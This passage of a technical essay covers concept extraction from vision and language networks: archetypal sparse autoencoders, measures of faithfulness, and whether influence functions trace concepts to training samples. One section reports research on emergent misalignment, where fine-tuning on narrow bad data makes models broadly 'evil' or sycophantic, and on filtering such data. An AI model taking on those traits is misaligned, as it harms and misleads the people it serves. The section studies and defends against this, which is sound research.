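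- *Groups of archetypes.* Some archetypes tend to be active together, which is what one would expect if they belonged to the same mixture. Other explanations could produce the same pattern.

If the hypothesis is true, it doesn't straightforwardly support the archetypal SAE. That method puts each atom in the hull of *complete* activations, and under the hypothesis each activation is a sum over several groups. An archetype for "brown", without an animal or a depth, may lie outside that hull unless the activations are centred. Archetypal analysis corresponds to the hypothesis with a single group.

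Fel and colleagues also prove that the activations alone generally do not determine the groups. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles but also of three line segments. Two methods could therefore describe the same set of possible activations and still find different concepts, traced to different samples. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers to choose between such decompositions, which would mean tracing a concept through the network as well as back to the data.

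## How much faithfulness does the constraint cost?

Concepts explain a network only to the extent that they account for what it computes. This property is called *faithfulness*. Researchers measure it in three ways:

- They compare the reconstructed activations with the originals.
- They replace the activations with their reconstructions, run the rest of the network, and see how much its output changes.
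- They predict the output from the concepts with a formula simple enough for a person to follow (a *surrogate*), and compare the prediction with the real output.

The usual score for reconstruction is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|A - ZD\|_F^2}{\|A - \bar{A}\|_F^2},$$

where every row of $\bar{A}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, or 100%. Predicting the average for every patch scores 0.

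### A narrower cone

An archetypal SAE builds its atoms from centroids, and averaging pulls centroids away from the edge of the data. For example, four patches might have the activations (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2). If we average (2, 0) with one of the middle patches and (0, 2) with the other, the centroids are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5).

If these centroids are the atoms, non-negative codes can reach only the cone between their two directions. The point (2, 0) lies outside it. The closest the codes can get is a multiple of the first atom:

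$$\frac{(2, 0) \cdot (1.5, 0.5)}{\|(1.5, 0.5)\|^2}\,(1.5, 0.5) = 1.2\,(1.5, 0.5) = (1.8, 0.6).$$

The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.4$, which is 10% of the point's squared length of 4. Codes of 1.5 and −0.5 would rebuild the point exactly, but an SAE's codes cannot be negative.

In general, the lost share of the activation's squared length is $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the cone. The loss is 0.8% at 5 degrees, 10% at the 18.4 degrees in this example, and 25% at 30 degrees. The same error looks larger in $R^2$, which compares it with the variance around the average. For the four patches, $R^2$ is 80%.

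The error comes from replacing the activations with centroids. The convex hull of the activations themselves includes (2, 0) and (0, 2), so atoms could be placed at those points with no error. Centring the patches would also remove the error, as it did for the rabbit ears.

### Published reconstruction scores

Two papers compare $R^2$ with and without the constraint. Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2. Brzozowski and Chung report $R^2$ for the runs in which they separated the effect of the constraint from that of its starting point. The last column shows the variance the constrained dictionary leaves unexplained, divided by the variance the unconstrained one leaves unexplained.

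| Experiment | Without the constraint | With the constraint | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel, DINOv2: TopK SAE and relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.5% | 89.3% | 1.02 times |
| Fel, DINOv2: semi-NMF and convex NMF | 67.4% | 55.5% | 1.4 times |
| Brzozowski, DINOv2: random start for the TopK SAE | 57.3% | 54.2% | 1.07 times |
| Brzozowski, DINOv2: centroid start for both | 57.0% | 54.2% | 1.07 times |
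| Brzozowski, Pythia-160m: random start for the TopK SAE | 93.7% | 75.8% | 3.8 times |
| Brzozowski, Pythia-160m: centroid start for both | 91.4% | 75.8% | 2.8 times |

In the first row, the constraint barely reduces faithfulness. The relaxed archetypal SAE also left about 2% of its atoms unused, while the TopK SAE used all of them.

The two dictionaries seem to reach similar scores in different ways. Fel and colleagues measured how often atoms that point in partly opposite directions are active together and cancel. The score was 136 for the TopK SAE and 0.012 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, but it also depends on the size of the codes, so the ratio means little. If the activations were not centred, the archetypal atoms would also share the average activation and so would seldom point in opposite directions.

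The loss in faithfulness is much larger for NMF, at 12 percentage points. Semi-NMF and convex NMF both need non-negative codes, and only convex NMF has to build its atoms from data, so this is a fairly direct comparison. However, training by gradient descent may have worked less well for convex NMF.

Faithfulness drops most on the language model. Starting the TopK SAE from centroids lowers its $R^2$ by 2.3 points, and adding the constraint lowers it by another 15.6, so the starting point explains little of the gap.

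### Why the two papers disagree

Fel and colleagues say that perfect reconstruction requires the extreme points of the data, which centroids do not preserve, but they claim that the relaxed version performs about as well as ordinary SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung are therefore only partly right to call their results consistent with the reduced reconstruction that Fel and colleagues acknowledge.

The two DINOv2 experiments are hard to compare because, even without the constraint, the SAE in the smaller experiment left about four times as much variance unexplained as the one trained on all of ImageNet. That difference, whatever its cause, is far larger than the effect of the constraint in either experiment.

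One possible explanation is the amount of training. Fel and colleagues processed about 12.5 billion activations. Brzozowski and Chung made 20 passes over pictures of rabbits, or between 5 and 7 million activations if the class was the size of one in ImageNet. The constrained dictionary has many more trainable parameters, so it may need more training to match an unconstrained one.

Slow training would also be consistent with the geometry. Brzozowski and Chung centred their activations, so missing corners of the hull should not limit reconstruction.

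The allowed shift, $\delta$, is another possible cause. The same $\delta$ can turn short atoms further than long ones, so it could nearly remove the constraint in one experiment and hardly loosen it in another.

The number of centroids may also matter. Fel and colleagues used 32,000, while Brzozowski and Chung used 4,096 in their separate experiment that followed Pythia-160m through training. With fewer centroids, each one averages over more varied activations and lies further from the edge.

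The constraint can therefore cause almost no loss of faithfulness for a relaxed dictionary with long training on a vision model. The Pythia-160m result is a good reason not to assume the same for language models. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to train both kinds of SAE from the same centroids on all of ImageNet, using several values of $\delta$, with and without centring.

### What relaxation does to the trace

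Fel and colleagues plot reconstruction against $\delta$ and conclude that a small relaxation brings the archetypal SAE close to the TopK SAE. Their main table has no $R^2$ for the strict version, so it does not show how much of the 89.3% depends on the relaxation.

The four patches illustrate how relaxation affects the trace. The first atom's sample weights are 50% each for (2, 0) and (1, 1). The relaxation can shift the atom towards (2, 0), always in the direction that turns it furthest, while the weights stay the same.

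| Length of the shift | Angle the atom turns | Error on (2, 0) | Weight of (1, 1) in the trace | Weight of (1, 1) that would give the new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 3.6° | 6.5% | 50% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 9.1° | 2.6% | 50% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 18.4° | 0% | 50% | 0% |

In the last row the finished atom is (1.5, 0), which is exactly three quarters of (2, 0). The trace still gives half the weight to (1, 1), although nothing of that patch is left in the atom's direction. The shift is (0, −0.5), and in terms of the patches it equals

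$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(2, 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1, 1).$$

The relaxation has subtracted the middle patch, but the trace does not show the subtraction. The relaxation recovers accuracy by bringing back the negative weights that the constraint was meant to exclude. Each shift in the table is perpendicular to the finished atom, so it accounts for none of the atom's length and can be detected only from the angle.

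If the shift $\Lambda$ has no limit, the dictionary $D = WC + \Lambda$ can be anything, because $\Lambda$ can make up any difference. Brzozowski and Chung switched off the constraint this way, freezing the weights and letting an unlimited $\Lambda$ serve as the whole dictionary. $R^2$ rose from 54.2% to 57.0% on DINOv2 and from 75.8% to 91.4% on Pythia-160m, but the atoms no longer depended on sample weights.

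Useful settings lie in between, and choosing one requires knowing how far the atoms turn as $R^2$ improves. Neither paper reports this angle. If the atoms are long, the relaxation barely turns them and the trace is nearly complete, but the relaxation can't improve the fit much for a patch that depends mainly on one atom. If the atoms are short, the relaxation can improve the fit much more, but the trace is less reliable.

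### From activations to predictions

A good reconstruction can still change the network's output. Suppose an output layer scores an activation $a$ as $(1, 0) \cdot a$ for "rabbit" and $(0, 3) \cdot a$ for "hare". The patch (2, 0) scores 2 and 0, which the softmax function turns into probabilities of 88% and 12%. Its reconstruction, (1.8, 0.6), scores 1.8 for both, so each animal gets a probability of 50%. If the vector for "hare" were (0, 0.3), the same reconstruction would lower the probability of "rabbit" only to 83%.

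*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses this sensitivity to argue against fitting concepts to activations alone, saying that a small reconstruction error gives no control over predictions because the output layer can magnify it. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a small error does limit the change in the scores, because the output layer is linear. Both points hold, since for a given network a class's score can change by at most the length of the error times the length of the class vector, but this limit may be too loose to keep the prediction from changing.

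Hull-constrained dictionaries could be worse than their $R^2$ suggests because of the direction of their errors. Many classifiers average the activations over all positions before the output layer, which cancels errors that point in random directions. But a cone that is too narrow pulls every patch near (2, 0) towards the middle of the data, and averaging does not remove errors that point the same way.

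$R^2$ can also miss errors in a few important activations. In an archetypal SAE for DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found the error spread evenly over the tokens, except for the class token, which had the largest error. Classifiers built on DINOv2 commonly use the class token, but it is only one of 261 activations per image, so its error has little effect on the average.

### Fitting concepts to the predictions

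FACE adds the network's predictions to the objective of NMF. It minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|A - ZD\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q),$$

where $P$ contains the class probabilities for the original activations and $Q$ those for the reconstructions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is $\sum_c p_c \log(p_c/q_c)$ for each image, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. In the rabbit and hare example it is 0.33. It also limits the total change in the probabilities:

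$$\sum_c |p_c - q_c| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT and with ICE, an older method that also uses NMF. They used 25 concepts per class and images that the network had classified correctly. These are the results for ResNet-34, an image classifier, on ten ImageNet classes:

| Method | Mean squared error of the activations | KL divergence of the predictions |
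|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

The methods rank in exactly the opposite order on reconstructing activations and on preserving predictions, with ICE best at the first and worst at the second. FACE's lead on KL divergence is unsurprising, since it trains on that quantity. Its advantage over CRAFT is small here but was larger on MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, where the KL divergence was 0.221 for FACE and 0.400 for CRAFT.

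Looking only at the most likely class hides much of the loss in faithfulness. For "English Springer", CRAFT and ICE kept the right label, but the other probabilities shifted a lot. In an unusually bad case, the COCO class "Train", the network recognised only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions. In Akash and colleagues' comparison across 500 ImageNet classes, CRAFT preserved 97.6% of the predictions, ICE 99.7% and FACE 99.8%.

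The extra term can change the concepts a person sees. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur on the body highest. Bhusal and colleagues take this as evidence that FACE is closer to the network's reasoning. FACE's better predictions support that view, but they do not show that fur is the right way to divide up what the network uses. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts as well as CRAFT's.

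FACE's atoms are also harder to trace. For fixed codes, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top A + \lambda\,(Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top (P - Q)\,F,$$

apart from entries that the rule against negative values holds at zero. The rows of $F$ are the class vectors. The first part is the usual combination of activations, and the second is a combination of class vectors, for which the formula gives no sample weights. Like the shift in a relaxed archetypal SAE, it improves the fit by adding something the trace leaves out.

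One could avoid this by keeping $D = WA$ with convex weights and adding the KL term to the objective. Training would then adjust $W$ to preserve the predictions, and the atoms would stay in the hull.

Constraints do not always make concepts less faithful, and a suitable one can apparently improve them. Akash and colleagues fix the codes in advance and learn the dictionary. A language model proposes concept names such as "pointy ears", and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scores how well each name fits each place in the picture. These scores are the codes. This method preserved all the predictions on the 500 classes. Learning the codes instead also preserved accuracy, but it sharply lowered the score on a test that deletes the most important concepts and measures how much accuracy falls. The constraint applies to the codes, however, so the result is little evidence about convex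 atoms.

### A surrogate that a person can follow

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) reject deletion tests because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly. It can also produce activations unlike any the network normally handles, and the network's output on those activations means little.

They also object to running reconstructions through the network. A person who sees a list of concepts and their importances does not reconstruct 2,048 numbers and apply the output layer. Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), therefore predicts the score for class $c$ with a weighted sum:

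$$\hat{y}_c = \sum_j \alpha_{cj}\, z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the amount of concept $j$ and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the importance that the explanation gives it for that class. SURF compares these scores with the network's over all classes. It also converts both to probabilities and reports half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make them agree.

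Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures by starting with a perfect explanation, which used the output layer's own class vectors and their lengths. They then made the importances random, and then the concept vectors as well. A good measure should show more error at each step. The table shows how often the predicted top class matched the network's, and SURF's probability error.

| Explanation | Match, ICE's measure | Match, ConceptSHAP's measure | Match, SURF | Probability error, SURF |
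|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9% | 97.5% | 0.86 |
| Random vectors and importances | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.88 |

ICE's measure ignores the importances, so it cannot detect that they are wrong. The measure from ConceptSHAP, another concept-extraction method, trains a small network with about a million parameters to turn concepts back into activations. Random directions still carry information about the activation, and the network can learn to extract it, in which case the high score reflects the network rather than the explanation.

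Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods with five concepts per class. The table gives results for five of them on a ResNet-50 that classifies images into 101 categories. MCD is Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery, and HU-MCD is a later version that finds its concepts in image segments.

| Method | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.88 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.63 |
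| MCD | 99.4% | 0.43 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.38 |
| TopK SAE | 99.2% | 0.20 |

Even the best of the five misplaces about a fifth of the probability, although all five look faithful if one counts only the top class. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that earlier measures overstated how faithful such explanations are.

The figures probably understate the faithfulness of CRAFT and ICE. CRAFT's importances are based on shares of variance, and ICE's on how often a concept raises the score, so neither should be multiplied by a code to get a class score. MCD's importances have the right units, which may partly explain why it does better. Most of the methods also fit their concepts to images of one class, while SURF tests them on images of every class. Testing on every class is reasonable for an explanation of the whole network, but it demands more than explaining why a picture of a rabbit received the label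 "rabbit".

### The missing measurements for convex dictionaries

None of these papers applies its measure to a hull-constrained dictionary. Bhusal et al. and Akash et al. compare their methods with forms of NMF whose atoms can lie outside the hull. Kumar and Ahuja tested an ordinary TopK SAE. They discuss the archetypal SAE only to criticise its plausibility score, which does not show how large the errors in the output would be.

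The closest evidence is that the Polytopal Neural Network lost 2.6 points of ImageNet accuracy by using archetypes. But that network trained together with its archetypes and could adapt to them, which a network that is already trained cannot do.

Fel and colleagues give a reason the constraint might help. If an atom points away from all real activations, changing the network's state along it may not engage any mechanism the network normally uses. A dictionary with such atoms could reconstruct well and still be a poor tool for experiments on the network. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with $R^2$, which measures only reconstruction.

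Kumar and Ahuja trained their SAE with the same software library that contains the archetypal SAE, so repeating their test with convex atoms should be fairly easy. At the last layer, the natural importance of an atom for a class is its dot product with the class vector $f_c$. The surrogate then gives the same scores as running the reconstruction through the output layer, apart from a constant for each class. With convex sample weights, this importance is

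$$\alpha_{cj} = f_c \cdot d_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,(f_c \cdot a_i),$$

the weighted average of the scores that the atom's own samples receive. For the "rabbit" vector (1, 0), the patches (2, 0) and (1, 1) score 2 and 1, so an atom with half its weight on each has an importance of 1.5. A person could therefore trace the importance to the same patches as the atom. In a relaxed dictionary, the shift adds $f_c \cdot \lambda_j$ to the importance, where $\lambda_j$ is the shift of atom $j$, and no sample accounts for that part.

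## Do the weights show which samples taught the network the concept?

The sample weights show which activations in the finished network add up to a concept vector. They don't show what would have happened to the concept if a sample had been missing from training, so they can't tell us which samples caused the network to learn it.

A network with one trainable number, $\theta$, is enough to show the difference. Suppose it turns a picture with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, into the activation $(x_1, \theta x_2)$. Training minimises the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta x_2 - y)^2$ over the three pictures below, which gives $\theta = 2$. The rabbit has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, so its activation is $(1, 2)$, and we use that activation alone as the concept vector for "rabbit".

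| Picture | $x_2$ | Target $y$ | Sample weight | $\theta$ after retraining without it | Concept vector after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | (1, 2) |
| hare | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | (1, 2.4) |
| donkey | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |

Every entry in the last column comes from running the rabbit picture through the retrained network. The rabbit has all the weight, but training without it leaves the vector unchanged because the other two pictures lead to the same $\theta$. Training without the donkey, which has no weight, turns the vector by 18 degrees.

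### Samples that taught the network nothing

Any picture produces activations, so an archetypal SAE can give weights to pictures the network never trained on. If someone runs 10,000 photographs taken after DINOv2 was trained through the network and fits an archetypal SAE to the activations, every atom gets sample weights that add up to one, even though none of those photographs can have taught DINOv2 anything.

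SAE atoms can get similar interpretability scores even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted TopK SAEs to trained Pythia language models and to versions with randomized parameters. They had a language model describe what activates each atom, then scored the descriptions by how well a language model could use them to pick out the activating tokens. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest, the random versions scored lower.

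Dictionaries from the random networks also have sample weights, and these would point to passages the networks never learned from. However, the atoms in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas those in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may simply preserve structure already in the text.

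A more realistic case comes from wildlife monitoring. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, that had been fine-tuned (trained further) to recognise individual gorillas. They trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to tell males from females by the network's activations. On gorillas used in neither the fine-tuning nor the probe's training, the probe's AUROC reached 0.91, meaning that a random picture of a male had a 91% chance of scoring higher than a random picture of a female.

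The probe's vector is a weighted sum of activations from gorilla photographs, but this doesn't show that those photographs taught the network about sex. The original DINOv3 separated the sexes about equally well before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning mainly changed the direction that represents sex. The cosine between the probe directions before and after was about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.25 in the last.

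### Influence functions

*Training-data attribution* addresses the causal question of which samples taught the network the concept. The direct method is to leave a sample out, train again and compare the two networks. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, describes this method as exact but says it takes too much computation for large models. *Influence functions* estimate the effect of leaving a sample out from a single trained network.

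Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on training sample $z$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over all $n$ samples. Now give $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The minimum shifts, but the gradient has to be zero at the new minimum as well. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives the rate at which the parameters move:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta),$$

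where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. By the chain rule, any differentiable quantity $f$ that depends on the parameters changes at the rate

$$I(z, f) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Leaving $z$ out corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-I(z, f)/n$.

Usually $f$ is the loss on a test example. To study a concept instead, one can set $f(\theta) = v \cdot a(x; \theta)$, the dot product of the concept vector $v$ with the activation of a test input $x$. The rest of the formula stays the same.

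In the three-picture example, with $v = (1, 2)$ and the rabbit as the test input, $f$ is 5. The formula predicts 5 without the rabbit, 5.67 without the hare and 4.33 without the donkey. Retraining without each sample gives 5, 5.8 and 3. The formula puts the three samples in the right order, but the drop it predicts for the donkey is only a third of the real one, because removing one of three samples is a large change.

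Influence scores for large networks have further errors because the Hessian is too big to invert, so researchers approximate it, often layer by layer. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks. An influence score is therefore a prediction about the result of retraining, which researchers can confirm only by retraining the network.

### Removing the images behind a concept

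Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 pictures. They then trained probes on the hidden layers for two concepts. One was "snakes", based on 17 ImageNet classes. The other was "high-low frequencies", a transition from fine detail to a smooth area, such as where fur meets a plain background.

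They ranked the training images by their estimated influence on the probe's average prediction over many test images. For this they used TRAK, a method related to influence functions that uses a random projection to make the gradients small enough to store and reuse. For snakes, the top images for deeper layers showed whole snakes, while those for an early layer showed textures common on snakes.

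Konz and colleagues next removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, retrained the networks from scratch and trained new probes. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept, even when the probes were restricted to a small number of neurons. They conclude that networks learn a concept from many images rather than a few special ones.

Other explanations are possible. The training set had roughly 2,200 images of snakes, and the largest removal took out more than four times that many images. Either the ranking left many snakes in, or the networks could separate snakes from other things after training on few or none of them. The second is plausible because the new probes still trained on the full set of snake pictures and needed only some features in the network that happen to distinguish snakes. The test for high-low frequencies was also coarse. It had 20 images, so one extra mistake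 would have changed the accuracy by five percentage points.

Removing samples did have a clear effect in a study of the course of training rather than its end. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applied influence functions to individual parts of small Pythia models, mainly *induction heads*, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, they make "B" more likely.

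The researchers repeated the stretch of training in which these heads form, but ignored the gradients from the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total. The heads formed later or more weakly, while ignoring the same number of random samples made almost no difference. The influential samples contained a lot of repetitive text, such as XML and LaTeX code. But the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without these samples, and continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of all samples.

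These samples therefore affected how fast the heads formed, not whether they formed. The same could be true of the samples for the snake concept. Konz and colleagues tested networks that had finished training, so their experiment could not have detected a delay. It is also unclear whether the result for heads applies to concept vectors. Chen and colleagues show only a few top-ranked text samples for SAE atoms and report no test of removing such samples from training.

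### Concept Influence

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) turn the concept version of the formula into a tool for filtering training data. They argue that the usual target, the loss on one test answer, favours training examples that share the answer's wording. Using a concept vector as the target should make the ranking depend more on meaning.

They also derive cheaper methods in a chain of approximations. If the Hessian is replaced by the identity matrix, the influence on the concept becomes, apart from its sign,

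$$v^\top M\, \nabla_a L(z),$$

where $\nabla_a L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, and $M$ describes how changing the parameters for one input affects the activation of another. Replacing $M$ with the identity as well leaves $v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$. *Projection Difference* substitutes a difference between two activations for this gradient, one for the answer in the training data and one for the model's own answer to the same prompt. *Vector Filter* drops the model's own answer, which leaves a plain dot product.

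| Method | Score of a training example | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | estimated effect on the loss for test answers | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | estimated effect on $v \cdot a$ for test answers | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | $v \cdot (a_{\text{training answer}} - a_{\text{own answer}})$ | 142 |
| Vector Filter | $v \cdot a_{\text{training answer}}$ | 57 |

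The times for the two slower methods do not include inverting the Hessian. The derivation is imprecise about signs, since training moves an activation against the gradient of the loss. Even so, the two shortcuts correctly give high scores to answers that contain more of the concept.

The main experiments concern *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples using vectors for the traits "evil" and "sycophancy" from earlier work, removed some from either end of the ranking and fine-tuned again. Another language model then scored the models' answers for the trait from 0 to 100.

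Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the trait score considerably. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a score of about 1, and training on only the selected part gave a score roughly ten times as high.

Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions throughout these experiments, and the shortcuts sometimes did better still. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference was the best method on the opinions and medical advice. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the mathematics problems, where the bad data look nothing like the "evil" answers in the test.

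Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of OpenAssistant, a real conversation dataset, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When it was fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter selected as safest, the model again reached 67 on instruction following, but its "evil" score was only 0.8.

These experiments test causation because they change the data and train again. However, they repeat only the fine-tuning stage, and they measure behaviour. The vector $v$ stays fixed. If retraining moved the concept to another direction, as it did in the last layer of the gorilla network, $v \cdot a$ could fall even though the network still represented the concept.

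### Composition weights as a cheap stand-in

Vector Filter is closely related to composition. A sample's contribution to an atom $d$ is its Vector Filter score times its sample weight, divided by a constant. In PCA, the weight is proportional to the dot product, so ranking centred activations by weight gives the same order as ranking them by Vector Filter. Vector Filter's good results therefore give some reason to hope that composition can predict influence, at least for fine-tuning data that resemble the concept.

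A large weight does not guarantee a large effect even if the network stays fixed. Suppose we drop sample $i$ from a convex combination and scale up the other weights to restore the sum of one. The vector then changes by

$$\frac{w_i}{1 - w_i}\,(d - a_i).$$

Removing a sample that matches the vector exactly can make no difference, even if the sample has 90% of the weight. In the invented "rabbit ear" trace, removing the brown rabbit, which has 40% of the weight, turns the vector by 7.1 degrees, while removing the donkey, which has only 10%, turns it by 6.5 degrees because the donkey is so unlike the other samples.

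To compare weights with removal on real data, Nolting and colleagues computed the representer weights of their probe for sex, then removed all the pictures of one gorilla at a time and refitted the probe. Young adult males, which are hard to tell from females, appeared four times as often among the most heavily weighted pictures as in the dataset. Gorillas that ranked high by weight also ranked high by the effect of removing them, but removing some of them improved the probe. No removal changed the AUROC by more than 0.016. The weights gave some indication of which gorillas affected the probe, but did not show whether including them improved it. The comparison covers only the probe, since the network itself stayed the same.

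Composition weights are most likely to predict influence when the dictionary uses the network's own training samples and training on them changed the layer only slightly, as in light fine-tuning. An output layer with an L2 penalty is the clearest case, because its weights come directly from the loss. In a network trained from scratch, each sample also shapes the lower layers and so affects the activations of all the other samples, an effect that $W$ does not include.

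The following experiment would show whether the proxy works:

1. Train a network and fit concept vectors to the activations of its own training images.
2. For one concept, add up the sample weights for each image and remove the images with the largest totals.
3. Retrain from several random starts. For comparison, also retrain on the full dataset and on datasets that lack an equal number of random images from the same classes.
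4. Measure how far the concept has moved in each new network.

The last step can compare the concept's scores on a fixed set of new images before and after retraining. It cannot use the cosine between the old and new vectors because, as Konz and colleagues point out, two separately trained networks may represent the same information in different coordinates. But if the new activations are a rotated copy of the old ones, $a' = aU$, and the concept vector has rotated with them, $d' = dU$, then the scores stay the same, since $d' \cdot a' = d \cdot a$. Applying the old sample weights to the new activations gives $d'$ without fitting another dictionary. These activations include those of the removed images, which can still pass through the retrained network.

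If the scores change much more after removing the highest-weighted images than after removing random ones, the highest-weighted images helped the network learn the concept. Repeating this test for many concepts would show whether larger weights predict larger changes, and whether they do so as accurately as influence functions do.

No one seems to have published this test for composition weights. It would be feasible at a small scale, since Konz and colleagues trained 20 networks for each version of their dataset.
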